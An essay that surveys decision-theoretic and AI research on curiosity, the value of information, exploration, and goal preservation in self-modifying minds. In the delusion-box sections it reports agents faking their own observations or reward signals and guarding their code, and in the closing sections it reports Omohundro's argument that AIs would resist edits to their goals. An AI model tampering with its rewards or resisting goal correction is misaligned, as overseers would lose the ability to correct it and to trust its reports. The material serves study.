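### When free information is not worth having

Good used "free" to mean more than having no price. Ahmed and Salow also count lost time and lost opportunities against a test. In the example, a mind at 50% should be willing to give up as much as 30 for the test, but a mind at 70% no more than 10. Neither should wait for the result if it would lose more than its limit through the delay.

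Good also assumed that knowledge affects your payoff only through your choices. This is false for people who enjoy a hopeful belief or suspense. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone who can read either a crime novel or a biography and would enjoy the novel more. If she reads a plot summary first, she will learn who the villain is, lose interest and read the biography, so she does better by choosing without the summary. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. If we describe it that way, we have to accept that learning something can remove an option.

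An agent must also expect to handle the evidence properly. Suppose the mind that is 99% sure of H knows that it panics at bad news, so a negative result would stop it from acting. A negative result would occur 20.6% of the time, and the mind would then give up an act with an expected payoff of about 92. Taking the free test would lower its overall expected payoff from 98 to 79, so it would be right to refuse. Some people who avoid information may be in roughly this position. An upgrade that made them better at weighing evidence would give them a reason to seek it.

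Ahmed and Salow think that even a mind without any such weakness might do better by looking away. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell the hand's position to within one on either side. If it points at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so you think the number is probably odd, when it is even. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. Suppose someone offers you one bet on odd and another on even, and each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. You will buy neither if you don't look, but if you do look, you will always buy the losing bet.

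The case works only if you can't tell exactly what you have seen. If you knew your evidence was that the hand was at 51, 52 or 53, you could work out that it was at 52, because no other position would have given you that evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance is possible. In this version, the problem also disappears if you put most of your confidence in the middle of the range, and sharper eyesight would solve it too. So I don't think anyone should expect better minds to avoid looking at clocks.

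Other minds create a more serious exception, because they can react to what you know. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player does worse if she sees the first player's move. Suppose two farms sell apples in one town, where the price of a crate is £12 minus the number of crates on sale, and growing the apples costs nothing. If neither farm can see what the other is bringing, the stable outcome is that each brings four crates, the price is £4 and each earns £16. If the second farm sees the first farm's delivery before choosing its own, and the first farm knows this, the first farm brings six crates. The second farm then does best by bringing three, so the price falls to £3 and the second farm earns only £9.

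The second farm loses money because the first farm knows it will look. Looking in secret would not have hurt the second farm. A mind with rivals might therefore benefit from proving that it had not learned something, but it would still want to know as much as possible about how its rivals would respond.

Schwarz describes a stranger case, in which the information itself is irrelevant. A reliable predictor has filled one of two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. You think the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box, worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average by your earlier probabilities. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts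 by what they cause, and looking out of the window can't change what is already in the boxes.

### Exploring and exploiting

Good's theorem applies when a mind can make an observation before a decision without giving anything up. But minds do much of their learning while acting, and trying something new means giving up what they could have got from the best option they already know. Decision theorists call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The textbook example is a row of levers that give rewards, with too little time to pull them all.

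Suppose one lever always gives you 6 points. You have never tried the other, and you think there is a 30% chance that it always gives 10 and a 70% chance that it always gives 2. The untried lever gives 4.4 points on average, so the known lever is better if you have only one pull left. With more pulls left, trying the new lever still loses you 1.6 points on average on the first pull, but there is a 30% chance that you will get an extra 4 on every later pull, which averages out to a gain of 1.2 per later pull. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if you have at least three pulls left, and with a hundred left it gains you about 117 points on average.

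A mind that expects to live for a very long time therefore has more reason to explore. This can justify exploring for longer, but it doesn't necessarily justify exploring forever. In this example, a single pull shows which lever is better, and after that the mind has no reason to pull the worse one again, however many pulls remain.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an extreme case, a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe without trying the candidates. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, without repeating any. It would also investigate any technology that might help. Once it expected only negligible improvements, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until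 the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to want cheesecake; they chose a simple goal for clarity. They also stipulate that a recipe's tastiness doesn't change once the mind has learned it. If tastes shifted, or if a rival might arrive from elsewhere, the mind would have to keep checking, but only as often as the expected benefit justified the effort. For the first million years, it would still have looked like an extremely adventurous cook.

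### The work without the drive

In humans, curiosity drives much of this exploration, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can also investigate because it expects to benefit. People who expect machines to be curious often reason that a mind with no delight in discovery would investigate nothing, and might even die because of some fact it had never learned. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma, though they agree that the danger is probably why animals evolved curiosity.

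Calculating the value of information is difficult when nobody could have foreseen its use. If you dig up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure, it is hard to see how you could have calculated beforehand that digging was worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans are already more curious about some mysteries than others. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes you very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes you slightly curious, and waking up to find your hand still attached to your wrist doesn't make you curious at all. Evolution tuned these reactions to what had tended to be useful. A different kind of mind could study the same history, learn that information sometimes proves useful for non-obvious reasons, and adopt a policy, such as investigating every squawk but digging up odd patches of ground only when that takes little effort.

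The mind can do this without foreseeing the treasure. If one odd patch in 10,000 hides something worth 50,000, digging up an odd patch is worth 5 on average, so the mind should dig whenever the effort uses less than 5 worth of resources.

A mind that calculated what was worth learning might well learn better than humans do. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning came from an angry Thor, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has not had time to adjust it. A calculating mind could turn to a new field as soon as it became valuable, and would never waste time on puzzle games.

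Telling this mind that curiosity is pleasant would not persuade it to become curious, just as you would not take a pill that made you care only about titanium cubes. If it doesn't choose acts by how they feel, the pleasure is no reason to change. Stockfish, a chess program, beats the best human players without anticipating any pleasure in winning. A mind that did want to feel good could arrange to feel good all the time, whether or not it discovered anything.

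Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, because nearly any goal gives a mind with finite resources a reason to use them efficiently. They consider this outcome the most likely, but not certain. They are more confident of the narrower claim that AIs will not specifically care about human-style curiosity.

### The cost of calculating

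Most investigations are much harder to value than the test in the earlier example, which had two possible results and left the mind with two choices. A mind deciding which of 30 yes-or-no questions to look into faces more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and the best act may be different for each. It also has to decide how long to spend on the calculation, which is another question about the value of information. At some point it has to stop calculating and decide whether to look. A drive lets it do this with little calculation. An animal that is attracted to new things gets a rough answer immediately.

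A mind that investigates every squawk avoids most of the effort of judging each case separately, but only because it has acquired a habit. The more a mind relies on such habits, the more curious it will seem to others, and the less it will gain by replacing a curiosity drive that already works.

This is a good reason to doubt that any mind will calculate the value of every fact it encounters, but a much weaker reason to expect a mind to love knowledge. An experienced driver can check her mirrors out of habit without loving it.

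### Becoming capable in the first place

A mind that has just started learning can't calculate the value of information well, because it doesn't yet have good probabilities to use in the calculation. This strengthens an objection from a commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, that a mind must become highly capable before it can plan its investigations well. The commenter also thinks that building a powerful mind without a curiosity drive would take developers quite a lot of effort. Developers have added rewards for curiosity to programs that learn to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that a beginner gets little guidance from the score.

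In a comment on Soares's essay, Gwern Branwen doubts that a learner always needs such a drive. Programs that act at random some of the time learn surprisingly well. An AI can also learn from the record of what humans have tried, including many videos of foolish stunts. Humans may have explored so much, through error or excess, that an AI could explore little itself, or leave exploration to a few of its copies.

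Random exploration and learning from human footage both have limits. If success takes fifty correct steps in a row, each with two options, random choices will succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts. Footage can't show things that no human has ever tried. An AI could perhaps match people by learning from their record, but to go far beyond them it would probably have to explore for itself. By then, it might be capable enough to explore deliberately.

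A learner might need curiosity only for a while. Developers could include the drive early in training and remove it once the mind understood why investigating was useful. People can already investigate without curiosity, as when they read a dull manual because they want the boiler to work. A mind without the drive might fail to notice when circumstances changed, but if its failures were obvious to its developers, they should also be obvious to a sufficiently capable mind, which could then correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chess. A player who wants to win will protect her pawns when it helps, and she will probably play worse if she is emotionally attached to them.

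All of this depends on the drive staying separate from the mind's other goals, so that someone can switch it off without changing them.

### Habits that become values

Training might not keep useful strategies separate from goals. Evolution favoured curiosity because it was useful, and humans ended up caring about discoveries that are no use to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, might likewise come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. If developers rewarded an AI early on for exploring at random, it might develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out. They also imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because this taste once helped it pursue a goal it has since outgrown.

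They expect any such desire to be very different from human curiosity. An AI might be fascinated by rare error messages and indifferent to the origin of life, but it would still have a narrow kind of curiosity.

Why a mind explores would also affect whether it replaced its drive to explore. A mind that explores only to serve its other goals has good reason to switch to a better method. If it wants to explore for its own sake, a calculation that lets it explore less is no improvement, just as a taxi is no improvement to someone who likes walking. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect pressure towards efficiency only where an AI doesn't already prefer to investigate in an emotional way. Whether training will produce that preference depends on how training works, so we can't infer it from the usefulness of information.

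There is a decent argument that capable machines will have some version of boredom. A system that generates text one word at a time can get stuck, because each repetition makes another more likely, and an agent that works alone for long periods needs a way to break out of loops. It may also need to look for new things to learn when its progress slows. If boredom is basically a mechanism for doing both over longer and longer timescales, useful agents will probably get bored.

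But a mechanism that stops an agent from repeating a failing plan need not interrupt a plan that is working. The cheesecake eater could have a good loop detector and still eat identical cheesecakes forever, because its plan is working. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind that started without a preference for novelty would never adopt one. A mind that acquired this preference in training might see the billionth identical cheesecake as a waste of the galaxy's resources.

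## Why seeking accurate predictions differs from seeking to learn

A mind that can choose what it observes can predict correctly without learning anything new. For example, if it eats identical cheesecakes forever, it will always know what the next one will taste like. This would give it everything it wanted if it wanted only to predict correctly, but not if it also wanted to learn. In ordinary life the two wants usually go together, because people get better at predicting things by learning about them.

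### Three coins

Suppose a mind can spend its time flipping any of three coins. It knows that the first has two heads and that the second is fair. The third is a mystery coin, which has either two heads or two tails, and the mind thinks these equally likely.

Information theorists measure the surprise of an outcome as −log₂ p, where p is the probability a mind gave it beforehand. An outcome that seemed certain carries 0 bits of surprise, one with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits.

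Information gain is how much an observation changes the mind's probabilities about the world. If the mind gives each hypothesis i a probability of pᵢ before the observation and qᵢ after it, then

information gain = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

When the mystery coin lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises from 0.5 to 1, so the gain is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Flipping the fair coin teaches the mind nothing about it, because the mind was already certain it was fair.

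| Coin | Surprise per flip | Information gain per flip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-headed coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mystery coin, first flip | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mystery coin, later flips | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A mind that wants correct predictions will stay with the two-headed coin, where its Brier penalty is zero, rather than the fair coin, where it can't do better than 0.25 per flip. A mind that wants surprise will flip the fair coin forever. A mind that wants information gain will flip the mystery coin once, then move on to something else.

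If a mind considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, the first flip carries 1 bit of surprise but only about 0.28 bits of information gain about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mind still can't predict the next flip, which again carries 1 bit of surprise, but it has almost finished learning about the coin, and the information gain has fallen to about 0.007 bits.

The difference matters much less when somebody else chooses the questions. A forecaster who has to predict the weather in London can improve her score only by learning about London's weather. If she could choose the place, she could pick a desert where it never rains, forecast no rain every day and get a perfect score. The more control a mind has over its surroundings, the more often it can choose something easy to predict.

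### Agents that want predictions and agents that want knowledge

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent with complete control over what it observes. They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI treats each possible world as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs the agent's observations. It gives every program a prior probability, discards those that don't match its observations so far, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could do this exactly, but the model shows what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

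Ring and Orseau compare four such agents, which reason in the same way but have different goals. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. It tries to make as many correct predictions as possible over a fixed number of future steps.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where h is everything that has happened to it so far and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the programs that are consistent with h. It aims to make ρ(h) as small as it can by some fixed point in the future. Imagine that there are only eight possible programs, all equally likely. Before the agent has seen anything, its utility is −1. An observation that rules out four of the programs raises this to −0.5, and if the agent rules out all but one, its utility reaches −0.125. It therefore looks for observations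 that it can't predict, because they rule out the most programs.

Ring and Orseau's other two agents are more familiar. A reinforcement-learning agent acts to get a reward signal that arrives with its observations, and a goal-seeking agent acts to get observations that show it has reached some goal.

### The delusion box

All four agents have access to a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with a different one. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any way an intelligent agent might tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

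The prediction-seeking agent will use the box. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true world has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, the agent will make only about ten errors before identifying that world. A complicated world has a much lower prior probability and causes many more errors. But the agent needs to make relatively few errors to discover that it has a box, and then it can stop learning about everything else. It could program the box to show it an endless row of zeros, then predict zero every time. It would then have shut out real observations, because any that got through might cause an error.

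The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box. It already knows what it has told the box to produce, so the output can't help it work out which of the many possible worlds containing a box is its own. It needs real observations to do that. It might occasionally turn the box on, but Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use it consistently.

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box to set its reward to 1, the highest possible value. It will do this by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The agent can leave its other observations unchanged and still see the world. The goal-seeking agent will fake evidence of success whenever that is quicker than succeeding.

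### When the world can alter the agent

A blind agent can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau therefore go on to let the world read and overwrite the agent's code.

In Ring and Orseau's simplified case, the world can turn the prediction-seeking agent into a "simpleton" that lets every observation through the box unchanged. The simpleton would face the full complexity of the world and make many errors. An ideal prediction-seeking agent that already knew how the world worked would therefore protect its code, much as an agent that wanted only to survive would. An agent that was still learning would have a harder choice, because it would need to watch for threats, but watching would cause prediction errors. Ring and Orseau think it might find the box quite appealing anyway.

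Wanting to survive is also a poor substitute for curiosity. Suppose an agent wants only to keep its code, and one action makes the world delete that code for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent has enough evidence of this, it will never try the action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton can't choose informative experiments, and this makes it more cautious. Staying intact isn't enough to satisfy it, though, because it also has to keep finding things out. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers specified. This is a fairly weak recommendation, since an agent that behaves as specified might still run experiments that people object to.

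Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and several of these concern agents that already know how their world works. When the world can alter the agents, Ring and Orseau also assume an infinitely fast computer to run the code. These are good reasons not to treat the results as forecasts about real machines. But the basic problem with wanting correct predictions doesn't depend on these idealisations. A mind that wants only to predict its own inputs, and can decide what those inputs will be, can easily get what it wants by making them predictable.

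### Caring about what lies behind the observations

People have some protection against delusion boxes because they often care about things they can't currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

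Hibbard proposes a similar design, in which the agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the world in that model. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent instead gets its utility directly from what it observes.

In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch that is either on or off. Every fourth step, the world sets it at random, and it stays put for the other three. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can match it on three steps out of four and has a 50% chance on the remaining one, so its average utility is

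(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

The agent doesn't use the delusion box, because replacing what it sees would force it to guess every time and average only 0.5.

This agent keeps observing the world, even though it wants accurate beliefs only because they help it match the switch, whereas the agent that wants correct predictions for their own sake blinds itself. An instrumental value can therefore protect accuracy better than a badly specified final value, but only as long as observation is useful. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would no longer have a reason to observe.

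His approach also requires designers to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model. He demonstrates the approach with two examples but gives no general proof.

A designer could try to apply the same idea to accuracy by building a mind that wants correct beliefs about the world outside the box. Faking its observations would not help that mind, because it would expect this to make its beliefs about the outside world less accurate. But it could still make the outside world easier to predict, for example by closing roads so that it could forecast traffic perfectly.

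### The dark room

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that human brains work to reduce prediction error. This theory is called predictive processing, and its most ambitious versions are meant to explain action, emotion and motivation as well as perception. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's version, the free-energy principle, holds that living things act to minimise free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise.

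The obvious objection to the theory that people act to minimize surprise is that they could avoid nearly all of it by sitting in a dark, silent room, and they don't want to. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argued that if we measure surprise only by how variable the raw sensory data are, creatures should head for the nearest dark room. Measuring it against whatever interpretation of the world a creature happens to have avoids this conclusion, but seems to make the theory true by definition.

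Friston replied that surprise always depends on the creature's model of the world. Suppose your model gives darkness and silence a probability of 1 in 100 at any given moment. Sitting in the dark room then carries 6.6 bits of surprise. Stepping outside and seeing one of 16 things you consider equally likely carries only 4 bits, so going outside is less surprising. A creature that had evolved to expect darkness would stay in the room, and Friston pointed out that some animals do live in caves.

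But you would presumably learn to expect the dark after a while. Your expectation of light and company can get you out of the room only if it persists despite the evidence that you are getting neither. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would make a person leave if it were persistent enough. But they doubt that this explains anything, because either people don't have such predictions or we can invent one for every behaviour. We could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they'll do good deeds.

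They compare this to an older dispute in psychology. B. F. Skinner thought reinforcement explained human behaviour. When people did things nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that if "reinforcing" could cover anything a person liked doing, it no longer explained why they did it.

Hunger doesn't solve the problem either. Someone lying in a dark room can predict that they will get hungrier and then die, so starvation need not surprise them. We also can't simply say that people have an unrevisable prediction that they will eat and drink, because hunger strikers and people on religious fasts do revise it.

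In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that brains make optimistic predictions, such as that the body will have enough glucose, and hold some of them with high confidence. If you go without food, that prediction becomes more and more wrong until you make it true by eating. A hunger striker has temporarily given more confidence to a social or political expectation. They also suggest that people expect to keep reducing their prediction errors, which draws them towards places where they can learn something.

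*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, a second letter by Sun and Firestone, adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation. People would still want to leave. The theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions, but explaining this by saying that people optimistically predict seeing their friends still relies on desire, since the prediction is optimistic only because they want to see them. Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. If you expect to drink too much tonight, you may take less cash to prove yourself wrong, whereas a mind that simply acted to fulfil its predictions would drink more.

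This last objection seems to me the most damaging.

 It needs no unusual room, and most people have tried at some point to prevent something that they expected to do.

If Friston is right, people leave dark rooms because of expectations that evolution and experience gave them. Somebody whose upgrade let them edit those expectations could make themselves feel at home in the dark, as cave animals do, and would then have no prediction error to drive them out.

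### Fewer errors in the long run

Another answer to the dark room problem is to count prediction errors over a longer period, since looking around may bring some surprises now but prevent more later. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Friston says the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, derive a form of exploration from this idea. In their account, a mind has fixed prior beliefs about where it will end up, which serve as its goals. It values a plan by how closely the plan's likely outcomes match these beliefs:

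value = entropy of the outcomes + expected utility.

Entropy is the average surprise of a plan's possible outcomes, so it is higher when the plan could lead to many different outcomes. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the mind's prior beliefs.

Suppose a woman's prior beliefs give a 90% probability to spending a holiday at the beach and 10% to spending it in the hills. Always going to the beach has a value of log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.15, and splitting her holidays equally has a value of −0.74. The best plan is to go to the beach 90% of the time, which has a value of 0. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people like variety when they buy chocolate bars, which are roughly equally good, but care less about it when they buy a car.

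This gives a mind a reason to vary what it does, but not necessarily to learn. The holidaymaker would still go to the hills 10% of the time after she had memorised every path.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer more directly in *Curious Inferences* (2020), arguing that a mind that wants to minimise error over a long period must minimise expected free energy, which includes a term for expected information gain. The mind will therefore leave the room to learn, even if it makes more errors at first. But it isn't obvious that this term follows from wanting to reduce error. Seth's three co-authors argued the same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that the most natural way of extending free energy into the future discourages exploration.

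Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't say whether the relevant period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also doubt that every reason for leaving the room has to do with better predictions. A terminally ill person may take an exciting trip with no time left to benefit from what it teaches them, and people replay songs they know by heart. Seth and colleagues grant that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework that produces testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

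Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent counts its errors over many future steps, but it still uses the delusion box, because the box will keep those errors low for as long as it works. Concern for the long run gives a mind a reason to explore if it will eventually have to leave the dark room, but not if it can make the room permanently safe.

### The noisy television

A mind that avoids surprise may stop learning, but so may one that seeks it. A surprise-seeking mind may keep watching a fair coin forever, because the flips stay unpredictable even after it has learned everything it can about the coin.

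Even Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is vulnerable to this. It assumes that every possible world is a deterministic program, so it can't conclude that a coin is random, only that the coin follows a program it hasn't identified yet. Each flip rules out about half of the remaining probability, and the agent could keep flipping forever, believing that it was learning.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent also considers worlds that contain real randomness, and its utility is information gain, as in the three-coin example. Once it is confident that a coin is fair, further flips hardly change its probabilities, so they give it little utility. They proved that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Like AIXI, it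 is an ideal that no computer could run exactly.

Researchers met the same problem when they trained real programs, and named it the noisy television after Schmidhuber's example of a screen of static. They often rewarded a program for errors in its own predictions, so that it would explore places it didn't yet understand. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2019), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the program switch it to a random channel. The program could never predict the next picture, so it could keep earning reward by changing the channel, which drastically slowed its progress towards the goal of the maze.

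### Schmidhuber's reward for progress

Schmidhuber had proposed a solution in the early 1990s, which was to reward a learner for getting better at predicting instead of for being wrong. He later expressed this in terms of compression. A learner that finds a pattern in its past observations can store them in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

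Both terms refer to the same observations, so the learner can't earn anything just by collecting more data.

Suppose a learner has recorded a thousand digits and sees no pattern in them. It needs about 3.32 bits to store each digit, or 3,322 bits in total. It then notices that they are the first thousand digits of pi, which it can generate with a program of, say, 300 bits. Its reward is the number of bits saved, about 3,000. If the digits were random, it would find no pattern and get no reward. If they were all zeros, it would get its reward almost immediately and then have no reason to keep looking at them.

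A learner of this kind should therefore get bored with both the dark room and the noisy television. Its weakness is that it can't know in advance where it will make progress. A hard subject may look exactly like noise until the learner understands enough to see the pattern, so someone who gave up on every subject after an hour without progress would learn very little mathematics.

### Six kinds of curiosity

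*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of rewarding a simulated agent for exploring. The rewards are called intrinsic because the agent generates them itself instead of receiving them from the world.

The agents moved around small worlds of 100 places each. Most of these worlds had four rooms joined by corridors. Some rooms were sinks, which were easy to enter but hard to leave, and some were sources, which had many exits to distant places. In stochastic rooms, an action took the agent to a random neighbouring place. The agents began with no knowledge of their world and estimated how likely each result of an action was from how often they had seen it.

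The method of estimation shows why surprise and information gain differ. Before an agent has tried an action, it gives each of the 100 places a probability of 1%, so the first result carries 6.6 bits of surprise. If the action always leads to the same place, the surprise falls to about 1 bit on the second attempt and 0.15 bits on the tenth. If the action leads to one of four places at random, the surprise settles at around 2 bits, even though the agent eventually has nothing left to learn about the action.

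Gruaz and colleagues ran the agents for 10,000 steps in 50 worlds, each with one room of every type, including a neutral one. The agents behaved as follows.

| Intrinsic reward | What earns the reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching places it has rarely visited | Soon visited everywhere almost equally often |
| Surprise | Results that it thought unlikely | Spent much of its time in the stochastic room |
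| Information gain | Results that change its model of the world | Explored well, then drifted towards random behaviour |
| Naive empowerment | Reaching places with many predictable options | Stayed mainly in places that it already knew |
| Maximum occupancy principle | Unlikely results and varied actions | Behaved like the surprise-seeker, but a little more randomly |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | Reaching places that are rare or hard to get to from elsewhere | Behaved like the novelty-seeker, but took longer to even out its visits |

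The surprise-seeking agent's preference for the stochastic room is a mild version of the noisy television problem. None of the six agents sought correct predictions for their own sake, but the one that sought naive empowerment came closest to sitting in a dark room. It sought options with predictable results and couldn't predict the results of actions it had never tried, so it placed little value on unexplored places. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it an accurate map from the start, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options.

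They also scored the agents on how many places they discovered, how accurate their models became and how evenly they visited the whole world. On average across 135 further types of world, the agent seeking information gain did best at discovery and accuracy, and the novelty-seeker visited places most evenly. There were exceptions, such as worlds with a sink, where agents that tried every action kept falling into it, so the novelty-seeker discovered places faster. An agent that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best score on all three measures in every type of world.

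The same pattern appeared when the agents had to find something useful. Information gain worked best when a reward was present from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. Novelty worked best when the reward appeared late and the agent was not told.

These worlds were tiny, and the agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently, so the scores may not carry over to minds that forget or have to take shortcuts. The worlds' rules also never changed, and the agents' learning method assumed they never would. Once the information-gain seeker had learned nearly everything about its 100 places, it had no preference between actions, because it had no reason to suspect that any place would change. A mind that believed its world could change would expect to learn something by rechecking places it already knew.

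## When a mind that can rewrite its goals keeps them

The agents in those small worlds could not change the rewards their programmers had given them, even when they had run out of things to learn. An enhanced human or an advanced AI might be able to change what it wants by editing its own brain or code.

The best-known argument about minds that can rewrite their goals is that they would usually choose not to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, which represent their goals, from modification. If he is right, a mind that values learning for its own sake would be as likely to keep that goal as any other.

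### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Once a system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A more efficient algorithm will improve its performance forever, but if a change subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly forever, judged by its current goals. It will therefore try to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.

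It will also want to know exactly what its goals are. Its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, and later versions of the system will want to make changes. Omohundro therefore expects it to write its goals as an explicit utility function and guard that function carefully. He imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would actively work against its original goal.

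Omohundro calls goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge like those humans feel. A mind could protect its goals without feeling any such urge, just as most people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

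Bostrom also notes that the argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new, so the argument doesn't show that it would keep curiosity that serves only as a means. A mind with no final interest in knowledge would have no such interest to preserve, and would protect its other final goals just as carefully. Bostrom thinks it would be no harder, and probably easier, to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one with scientific curiosity.

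### Pills that change what you want

The usual illustration involves Gandhi. In the version in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what it does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will reject an edit that would remove that goal, because fewer paperclips would result.

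In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask you to imagine an alien pill that would make you care about tiny titanium cubes above all else. After taking it, you would beg not to go back to caring about your own happiness, since you would then make fewer cubes, but that is no reason to take the pill. In their reverse example, an AI that wants titanium cubes considers becoming a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it stays as it is.

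These pills would replace something you value with something you don't, but many possible edits are less alarming. The forum post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* contrasts Gandhi with someone who has an untreated pollen allergy, who must care about pollen to finish a thought without sneezing but would presumably be delighted to stop caring. The post asks whether our willingness to edit away a concern is a good guide to whether it matters morally. That willingness is at least a fair guide to whether the concern is a final value for us. A medical researcher who would happily lose her curiosity, so long as the cures kept coming, values curiosity only as a means to cures.

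### A model of minds that edit themselves

Gandhi judges the pill by the values he has now. A mind that judged it by the values it would have afterwards might find it very attractive. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* to find out when it fails.

At each step, their agent acts in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. An agent that stops touching stoves after burning itself may have been following the same policy all along. Their agent can change its policy or utility function in any way at any time, which overstates what a real mind could do. But if an agent with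 that much freedom leaves its goals alone, one with less freedom should too.

The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent cares less about later steps, multiplying the score by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. A constant score of r per step is therefore worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 10r, and no future can be worth more than 10.

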